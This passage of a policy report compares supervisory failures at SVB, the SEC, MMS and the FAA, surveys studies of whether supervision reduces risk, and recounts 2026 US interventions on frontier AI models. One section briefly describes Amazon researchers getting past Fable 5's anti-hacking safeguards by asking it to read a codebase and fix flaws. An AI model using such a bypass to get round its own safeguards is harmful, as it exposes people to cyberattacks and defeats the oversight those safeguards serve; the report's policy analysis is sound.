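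Staff numbers explain less of the supervisory failure at SVB. The bank had a dedicated supervisory team of 15 people by the end of 2022, about the size that seems reasonable for an AI developer. The team might have done better if it had started earlier, since supervisors' hours on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019 while the bank grew rapidly. Across the Federal Reserve, supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%.

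These causes need different remedies. A duty to report near misses would have helped MMS, but probably not the SEC, which already had detailed complaints. Taking revenue collection away from MMS addressed its conflicting missions, but the Federal Reserve had no comparable function to remove. Its supervisors were responding to signals from their own leaders.

### Capture and its remedies

*Material capture* happens when officials favour a company because they hope to gain from it, typically through a well-paid job later. *Cultural capture* happens when officials who have spent years with a company's staff, and admire them, come to see problems as the company does. They may still believe that they are being tough.

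The FAA is the clearest example of capture among the four. Its managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on how much protection the MAX's rudder cables needed from a burst engine. At the SEC, Madoff's reputation seems to have impressed junior examiners, a mild form of cultural capture. Some MMS offices had a history of ethics violations, but the commission's chief counsel found no evidence that these played any role in the Deepwater Horizon blowout. *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (offshoreenergy, 2011) discusses this finding.

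Capture is different from political direction, although they can look the same from outside. If elected politicians want lighter regulation and appoint people to provide it, officials who comply are doing roughly what they should in a democracy. Moving staff between companies does not address political direction. SVB seems to have been at least partly a case of it, and Carrigan's account suggests that MMS was too.

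Wills lists a number of remedies for capture, and the four cases suggest which are likely to work.

*Rotation* means moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, so that a new team looks at each one afresh. This caused problems at SVB, where a new team took over in 2021, just as the danger was growing. The team needed months to understand the bank and was reluctant to contradict the satisfactory rating that the previous team had just given. In AI, a generation of models can last only a few months, so it would make more sense to replace team members one at a time.

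*Cooling-off periods* make officials wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised. They address material capture directly, but an AI agency already has to recruit from companies that pay far more, and a long wait could deter the people it most needs unless the government paid them during it. None of the four inquiries found that the prospect of a job was a main cause of the failure, although this kind of influence would be hard to detect.

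*Cross-firm examinations*, which compare firms on a single subject, seem the most useful remedy because they can reveal a problem that a firm's regular supervisors have stopped noticing. For example, SVB's share of uninsured deposits was about twice the industry's. AI supervisors could compare developers on measures such as the share of agent activity they monitor, and require any developer that did much worse than the others to explain why.

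*Overlapping agencies* are harder to capture consistently, because a company would have to win over more than one. But each agency can also more easily wait for the others. The Federal Reserve shared responsibility for SVB with a California agency, and the draft enforcement agreement was about to go back to that agency for another review when the bank failed. The SEC's two teams on Madoff wasted effort and did not really check each other. Overlap seems helpful only if each agency can act alone and knows what the others have found.

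Wills also suggests outside reviews of supervisors, off-site work, hiring people with varied views, and appointing someone to argue against the prevailing opinion. Reviewers need to be independent of the supervision they review. In 2022, Federal Reserve staff in Washington gave the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks the highest grade, "Strong", although some of them also took part in that supervision. An official whose job was to argue that SVB was about to fail would have been valuable in an office that worked by consensus, provided senior staff had to answer the argument.

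#### Capture in AI policy

The best-known study of regulatory capture in AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, nine control of information, and seven deference to companies because of their status.

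The study records what a small group of experts believed before the laws and incidents of 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how much influence companies have now. It is still useful because companies can use most of these channels to influence legislators as well as supervisors. A company that shapes the wording of a narrow rule doesn't need to influence the official who enforces it. Industry influenced the rule itself when its complaints delayed MMS's safety requirement. Supervision gives companies more chances to win over officials, but a rule that companies have shaped may bind everyone for years.

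### More access, or more of the same?

People who favour stronger supervision conclude that supervisors need wider access and earlier powers. MMS couldn't spot a pattern in near misses that nobody had to report. The FAA couldn't judge software that Boeing hadn't fully described. SVB came under closer supervision only when its assets passed $100 billion, and supervisors had avoided applying the stricter standards early because they feared overstepping. They argue that these failures happened where supervision was thin, late or delegated, and that an AI regime that started with the same weaknesses would repeat them.

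Sceptics answer that these agencies ignored information they already had. The Federal Reserve knew of SVB's poor liquidity planning for 16 months. The SEC had been told in detail what Madoff was doing, and the FAA had its own forecast of more crashes. More information might even have hurt, by giving officials more to read and another reason to wait. On this view, wider access doesn't fix the basic problem of incentives, because an official who intervenes wrongly gets the blame at once, while one who waits will usually be fine.

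A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose supervisors prevent a disaster only if they get the crucial information, recognise what it means and act in time. With invented figures, an agency like the Federal Reserve might have a 90% chance of getting the information, a 50% chance of recognising what it means and a 40% chance of acting in time, or 18% overall. Perfect access to information would raise this only to 20%, but doubling the chance of timely action would raise it to 36%. An agency like MMS might have chances of 20%, 50% and 60%, or 6% overall. Increasing its chance of getting the information to 90% would raise this to 27%.

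By the same calculation, a supervisor would need to succeed about 80% of the time at each step to prevent half of all harm, the figure used in the earlier comparison with rules.

Deepwater Horizon best supports the case for wider access, although the hasty approval of the cement plug doesn't. Madoff best supports the sceptics, because the SEC needed no new powers to check whether he was trading. At Boeing, the events before the 737 MAX was certified support wider access, while those after the first crash support the sceptics. Silicon Valley Bank mostly supports the sceptics on access, but it also supports earlier intervention, because supervisors would have had more time if they had started paying closer attention sooner.

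The AI incidents of 2026 are also mixed. Wider access would have revealed little about the incidents that OpenAI itself discovered only months later. But supervisors who learned of the warning signs in late May would have faced the same decision as the Federal Reserve in 2022, with weeks to act instead of months. They would have needed some reason to act before they fully understood the problem.

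### Would fixed rules have done better?

The sceptics usually propose a requirement that outsiders can check instead. This would probably have worked against Madoff. He could hardly have run the scheme on that scale if an independent firm had been required to hold his clients' shares, or to confirm regularly that they existed. But the confirming firm would have to be competent and honest. Madoff had an outside auditor, a tiny firm whose one active accountant later pleaded guilty to fraud.

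Stricter rules might also have saved SVB, or at least exposed its weakness sooner. The capital rules let the bank leave losses on its bonds out of its reported capital unless it sold them, so it looked healthy. Until December 2022, SVB was also exempt from a standard rule on how much ready cash a bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, though not necessarily saved it. But the government had deliberately loosened the rules for banks of this size. Rules don't depend on a supervisor choosing to act on warnings, but legislators and agencies can weaken them for the same reasons that supervisors hesitate.

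The other two cases are less favourable to rules. The MAX apparently complied with the existing rules, and MMS had a rule about cement plugs but let an official approve an exception. A legislature could remove such exceptions, but the rule would then sometimes forbid a safer procedure.

In most of these cases the danger was old. Banks had lost money on long-term bonds before, Ponzi schemes are at least a century old, and drillers have always feared blowouts. Boeing's MCAS software was new, but engineers have long known not to rely on a single sensor. We can therefore learn only a limited amount from these cases about unforeseen dangers, which are the main reason for wanting supervisors in AI. Still, it is discouraging that officials missed even well-known dangers.

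### The reforms that followed

After Madoff's fraud, the SEC required many investment advisers who control clients' money to undergo surprise checks by independent accountants. Congress created rewards for whistleblowers in 2010 and put the auditors of brokerage firms under PCAOB inspection. These are mostly narrow measures aimed at the exact weakness Madoff exploited. They also depend on auditors, and inspectors still found faults in most of the brokerage audits they selected in 2026.

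Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished MMS on June 18, 2010, less than two months after the explosion, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. Two agencies eventually took over its leasing and safety work, as the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program for Increased Agility* (2021) describes. The commission had wanted to go further and create an independent safety agency, with a director appointed for five or six years and a budget funded by industry fees.

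The commission also recommended combining rules with judgement. It wanted stricter detailed standards, at least as demanding as those of other oil-producing countries. For deep or unusual wells, it also wanted each company to submit a safety case, the approach that Schuett and colleagues suggest for AI. This division is sensible because detailed standards suit routine work, while a safety case can cover what is specific to one well.

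After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that still let Boeing employees act for the FAA, but gave the agency more control over which ones could. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In January 2024, a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the FAA's ineffective oversight among the contributing factors. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, so the accident is weak evidence about the new disclosure duties, but the FAA had evidently not become a reliable overseer of Boeing in general.

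The response to SVB has been the least durable. In 2023, Barr signalled stricter rules for medium-sized banks and changes to supervision, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*. That July, the banking agencies proposed making more banks count unrealised losses on some of their securities in their capital, but the proposal was never adopted. Tarullo reports that the agencies included such a change in a March 2026 proposal that was much more favourable to banks overall. The Federal Reserve also plans to cut its supervision staff, so the rule may survive in some form while the agency loses many of the people who would notice a bank getting around it.

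## Beyond the famous failures, does supervision reduce risk?

The four inquiries can't show how often supervision works, because governments hold inquiries when it fails. Nobody writes a report when supervision leads a bank to sell some risky bonds or a factory to mend a valve. Suppose one agency prevents nine disasters in ten and another prevents only one in ten. An inquiry into a disaster that either agency failed to prevent would probably find much the same things, such as warnings that officials received and reasons why they waited.

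Comparing closely supervised firms with lightly supervised ones doesn't show whether supervision reduces risk, because officials concentrate on firms already in trouble. This can make supervision look like the cause of failures. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. They found that more than 80% of the banks that failed had faced a public enforcement action beforehand, compared with 35% of those that survived.

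A useful study needs firms that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to how risky they were. Researchers have occasionally assigned inspections at random, but more often they have had to rely on administrative accidents that gave some firms more supervision than others.

### When the supervisors left

The most dramatic accident happened in 1983, when the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", in five states from Mississippi to New Mexico moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thrifts mostly made home loans. The office offered its staff little help with moving, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

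*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares the unsupervised thrifts with thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. Federally chartered thrifts faced the same legal requirements across the country throughout, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from the effect of rules. By the end of 1985, the share of assets in risky property investments, which Congress had recently allowed, had risen by about 7 percentage points more at the unsupervised thrifts than at the others. The unsupervised thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital looked slightly better, but only because they made more use of accounting devices that inflated it.

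Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30% and caused roughly 24 additional failures, costing the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that risky assets were as dangerous in this district as in the others. Thrifts in the district also stayed open longer after becoming insolvent, which made their failures more expensive.

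The Texas oil and property boom does not seem to explain the extra risk, because similar commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. The extra risk stopped growing in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. These staff had no previous knowledge of the thrifts, so supervisors can apparently do some good before they know a company well.

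The study is also relevant to the choice between checking rules and using judgement. The thrift regulators divided the work between examiners, who checked the books for technical compliance, and supervisors, who could judge the quality of loans and managers and press a board to make changes. Most of the supervisors left, while the examiners lost fewer people. The study can't show whether compliance checks could have controlled the risk without supervisors, because the number of examinations also fell by 28% and many of the remaining ones took less than a day. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) added "and Examination" to the title of the published version, which more accurately reflects that the thrifts lost both.

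### The effect of extra attention

Few governments would consider removing nearly all their supervisors, so it is more useful to know what additional supervision achieves. To study this, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the Federal Reserve's division of the United States into 12 districts. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that is among the largest in its district may therefore get more attention than a very similar bank in a district with bigger banks.

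Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the top-ranked banks than at similar banks elsewhere. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The closely supervised banks were about as profitable as the others and did not grow significantly more slowly.

A region's largest banks may also be safer for other reasons, such as weaker competition. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but admit they can't rule it out. They also can't tell which of the supervisors' activities mattered. They suggest that supervisors may pass good practices from one bank to another, as Wills hopes supervisors of AI developers would do. All three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks. Many of the best banking studies come from Federal Reserve economists, partly because the data are confidential,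 which also makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat.

Random assignment protects much better against hidden differences between firms. California's workplace safety regulator picks some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

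This is good evidence that inspections can reduce harm cheaply. But safety inspectors mostly enforce written standards, so the evidence supports checking compliance with narrow rules at least as much as it supports broad supervision.

### Random checks or an official's choice?

The Gujarat pollution regulator that took part in the experiment on private auditors also let researchers test its own inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random too, so officials could not choose which plants received them. Of the studies, this comes closest to a direct test of a fixed rule against an official's judgement.

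The extra inspections only slightly increased the plants' compliance. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials had chosen themselves. Officials had been targeting the plants they expected to be the dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got less than one.

The result may have been weak because random inspections were badly aimed, or because the regulator was already inspecting the worst plants so often that further visits anywhere would have added little. To distinguish between these explanations, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator chose its targets and how plants responded, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In the model's simulations, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

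That factor of three is strong evidence for discretion, but it depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also covers only discretion over where to inspect, while Wills would give officials discretion over remedies too. And the comparison was with random assignment, which is about the least informed rule a regulator could follow. A rule that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings might have achieved much of the same benefit without discretion.

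The regulator did this well despite having poor information about which plants were polluting, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. This finding and the audit experiment suggest that honest measurements and good targeting matter more than frequent visits.

An AI supervisor would constantly have to choose which teams and which of billions of agent runs to inspect, though with only about five frontier developers it would have little need to choose between companies. Random sampling is poor at catching rare incidents, so the freedom to follow a suspicion could be even more useful than it was in Gujarat, provided officials have some basis for it.

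### Private knowledge and personal judgement

It is hard to establish whether bank supervisors know anything that outsiders don't. American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the ratings are good at predicting failure a year ahead. Tomy (2026), an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago, considers this an easy test. A simple formula based on companies' accounts can predict bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy, and examiners may give the worst rating only once everyone can see that a bank is about to fail.

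Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with the ratings of 2,593 US bank holding companies. They predicted each rating from public information and studied the gap between the predicted and actual ratings. The gap was larger when examiners worked on site or within 50 miles of the bank, as one would expect if they were learning things in person. Beyhaghi (2026) also reports that lenient ratings were followed by more bad loans. But as Tomy points out, the gap reflects the examiner's personal judgement, random error and anything the prediction omitted, as well as private information.

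Examiners' personal judgement evidently matters a good deal to a bank's rating. Most American banks get a different lead examiner from time to time, so no examiner should consistently get the worst banks. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) uses this rotation to estimate how much a rating depends on the examiner. Its sample covers 14,679 examinations by 2,407 lead examiners between 1998 and 2020, according to Repullo (2025), who commented on a later draft.

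A healthy bank, one that deserves a 2, has an estimated 4.2% chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory 3 or worse because of the examiner. If these chances were independent, a bank examined yearly would have about a 35% chance of at least one such rating in ten years. An estimated 5% of these banks get a 1 instead, and therefore less supervision than they should. A bank that draws a tough examiner raises more capital and lends less for years afterward. Banks in states with unpredictable examiners seem to do the same as a precaution.

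Examiners' ratings predicted which banks would deteriorate better than a simple model that used only the hard data. Examiners base about half of a bank's overall rating on their opinion of its managers, which is the most subjective part. Silicon Valley Bank was rated unsatisfactory only on management, and got a satisfactory 2 on every other measure.

The later draft, *Weighted Noise*, finds that machine-learning models beat the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks. It recommends moderately limiting the weight examiners can give to subjective matters, which would make the ratings more accurate and more consistent. Repullo thinks the paper should soften its claim that the most discretionary examiners add only noise, because the difference behind it is only marginally significant. He adds that noise encourages banks to be prudent. A developer facing an unpredictable official might also become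 more careful, but might instead tell the official as little as possible.

### Strict and lenient supervisors

How strict supervisors are also depends on who employs them. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared state and federal ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, which also reported state regulators' objections to the study.

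Banks whose state supervisors were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later. The study attributes the leniency to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state officials hoped for jobs in banking. Cooling-off periods would therefore have done little about this form of leniency. If a government sees its AI companies as national champions, its supervisors might be similarly lenient, even if none of them wanted to work for a developer.

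Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that happened to be due for a federal examination early in the crisis faced stricter supervision throughout it, because the overstretched agencies concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of closing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%. The banks that failed under strict supervision closed about a year sooner, and their failures cost the insurance fund less, a saving of around 9% of the banks' assets.

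Timing probably explains the apparent contradiction with the thrift study, in which weaker supervision led to more failures. Supervisors could have discouraged bad loans before the thrifts made them. By 2008 the loans had already gone bad, and a strict supervisor could only make banks admit their losses and close the hopeless ones earlier.

Strictness also had a drawback, because the strictly supervised banks lent less, even in categories where few borrowers were defaulting. This differs from what Hirtle and colleagues found, perhaps because they studied extra attention in both good and bad years rather than strictness in a crisis. Correia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Granja and Leuz in which supervision led banks to correct weak management and lend more. So supervision can slow an industry down, but it doesn't always do so.

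Tomy objects that the 2008 results show only that strict supervision is effective. The objection matters because supervisors often aren't strict when it would help most. Beyhaghi's results suggest that American examiners are lenient before crises and strict afterwards. The 2018 law that loosened requirements for banks such as SVB fits this pattern. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied 91 bank holding companies and found that the large ones that benefited from the law took more risk afterwards, earned more and spent less on compliance. But the law changed rules and supervision together, so the study can't show which change mattered.

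### From banks and factories to AI developers

Supervision can reduce risk, but most of the effects measured in these studies are modest. The earlier comparison between rules and supervisors assumed that a supervisor removes 50% of all harm. The studies found 9% fewer injuries and 15% to 25% fewer bad loans. The thrift estimates imply that normal supervision had been preventing about one failure in six, although it also made the remaining failures cheaper. Most of these figures measure the effect of adding some supervision to what already existed, so they understate what a whole regime achieves, but 50% still looks optimistic.

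If a supervisor removed only 20% of the harm in that example, the benefit would just cover the costs, and the rule would do better unless nearly all the harm came from unforeseen dangers. With ten times as much harm and the same costs, the supervisor would do better if unforeseen dangers caused more than 77% of the harm. But the assumption that the rule removes 80% of the harm it targets has no better support. If the rule also removed only 20%, the supervisor would do better in the higher-harm case if unforeseen dangers caused more than 9% of the harm. The evidence from other industries therefore can't settle the comparison, because nobody has measured how well narrow rules would work for AI either.

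Measuring the effect of AI supervision directly would be very difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that supervision halves this. The chance of ten years passing with no catastrophe would be about 36% without supervision and about 60% with it. Either a quiet decade or a single catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence about whether supervision was working.

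The banking researchers faced a milder version of this problem. Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and colleagues measured bad loans and volatile earnings instead. An AI supervisor would also have to rely on indirect measures, such as counts of unauthorised actions by agents. But Kandrac and Schlusche were able to use thrifts in other districts to confirm that the risky assets they counted made failure more likely. No one can yet do that for AI, because there have been no catastrophes to compare the smaller incidents with.

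Better supervision might also make the numbers worse by revealing problems that already existed. Bank examinations often force troubled banks to correct their accounts, and Correia and colleagues estimate that these corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital in its last five years. Similarly, a good AI supervisor would probably cause reported incidents to rise at first, and a minister who judged the agency by that number might cut its budget.

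A deeper difference is that a thrift's managers knew they were making risky loans, and they made more of them when nobody was watching. Supervision should similarly deter an AI company from knowingly skipping a test to release a model sooner. For problems the company hasn't noticed, like most of OpenAI's incidents in 2026, a supervisor would have to make the company look for them, which is closer to what the pollution inspectors did when they measured the air themselves.

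A government could still learn something if it planned to from the start. Officials could choose most of their deep examinations but assign a small share at random, by company, subject and date. If they kept finding serious problems they hadn't suspected in the random examinations, they would know their targeting was poor. The government could also occasionally have two teams judge the same evidence separately, to see how often they disagree. According to Repullo, state and federal examiners who rated the same bank at the same time disagreed in 28% of cases. AI supervisors would probably disagree more often, because they have less experience and no agreed measure of risk.

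## What happened when the US government acted without settled rules in 2026?

The bank supervisors and safety inspectors in these studies worked under statutes that defined their powers. In June 2026, the US government began restricting frontier models without a statute written for that purpose. The events that followed are the most direct evidence available of how officials use discretion over frontier AI. But the officials acted with hardly any procedure, which is not what advocates of supervision propose.

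### A voluntary review

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would instead improvise a response when a serious threat appeared, which was "a recipe for overreach". Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*, but he and Frazier gave this warning before the government restricted the company's models in June.

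Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials select together. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

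The review covered only cyber capabilities. It also applied only to models planned for release, so it would have missed the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

Critics found the order vague on the most important points. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that it does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay with such partners before public release. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the review lacked "the ability to say no". Officials who found a danger would have to persuade the company to act or look for authority in another law.

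### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations.

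Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

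The two sides disagree about nearly everything that led up to the letter. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. They said Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

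Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had called to ask for Fable's removal within 90 minutes without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

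The technical evidence published since then favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. If this is right, removing Fable protected very little. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't compare this with the government's own assessment, because the government left no public written record of one.

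The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The dispute left Anthropic with new obligations. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for the affected models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms put Anthropic under something like supervision, but no legislature had written them, and the public knew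 of them only because reporters saw the letter.

### Did the law allow it?

Commerce relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that new regulations normally require. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its letter applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

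The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model amounts to exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. An Anthropic employee who hands over the model's weights is probably releasing it. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. According to the essay, calling this a release is a considerable stretch, partly because Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

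Commerce might answer that a foreign laboratory can *distil* a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay replies that export rules already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because a model's answers could be controlled information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That theory supports blocking dangerous answers better than blocking every foreign user. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted that existing law covered it.

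No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its lawyers invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

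Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government lifted the controls one week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case after access returned. The government therefore never had to defend the controls in court, and it could use the same power again.

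### OpenAI's delayed release

The government handled OpenAI differently. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

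OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said publicly that it should not become the "long-term default", as Fortune (2026) reported. The arrangement may not have been fully voluntary. Commerce had forced a rival to withdraw its two best models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI could easily imagine that it might face similar action if it refused.

The public launch followed 13 days later, on July 9. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is roughly what advocates hope informal supervision will achieve. Officials raised concerns early, the company responded, and nobody had to switch off a product that customers already relied on. But the public doesn't know what OpenAI changed or whether the changes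 made the model safer, and Altman has a reason to praise officials whose goodwill he will need for the next model.

### A framework that few could read

The agencies finished the review framework by the August 1 deadline. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on August 4, according to Semafor. The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, and the administration kept the text from the public.

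Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a source familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either criterion. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and several officials, rather than one agency, then review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access. This limit on access is stricter than one would expect from a voluntary scheme, because it restricts how a company may use its own model internally.

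The framework appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers might welcome this, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework would also miss the Chinese open models that worry US officials most.

Twenty-eight organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed these while it was writing its own rules for frontier AI, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture.

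### The request to pause cryptography research

In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported a less visible intervention. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reportedly told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

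VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem.

On December 5, the two leading companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not announce a pause. Three days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed accounts that it had asked for one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies received something close to an order, a suggestion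 they were free to ignore, or no such request from the NSA.

The official warnings were also hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from December 2. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A company deciding how quickly to replace its encryption would want to know whether that is the case.

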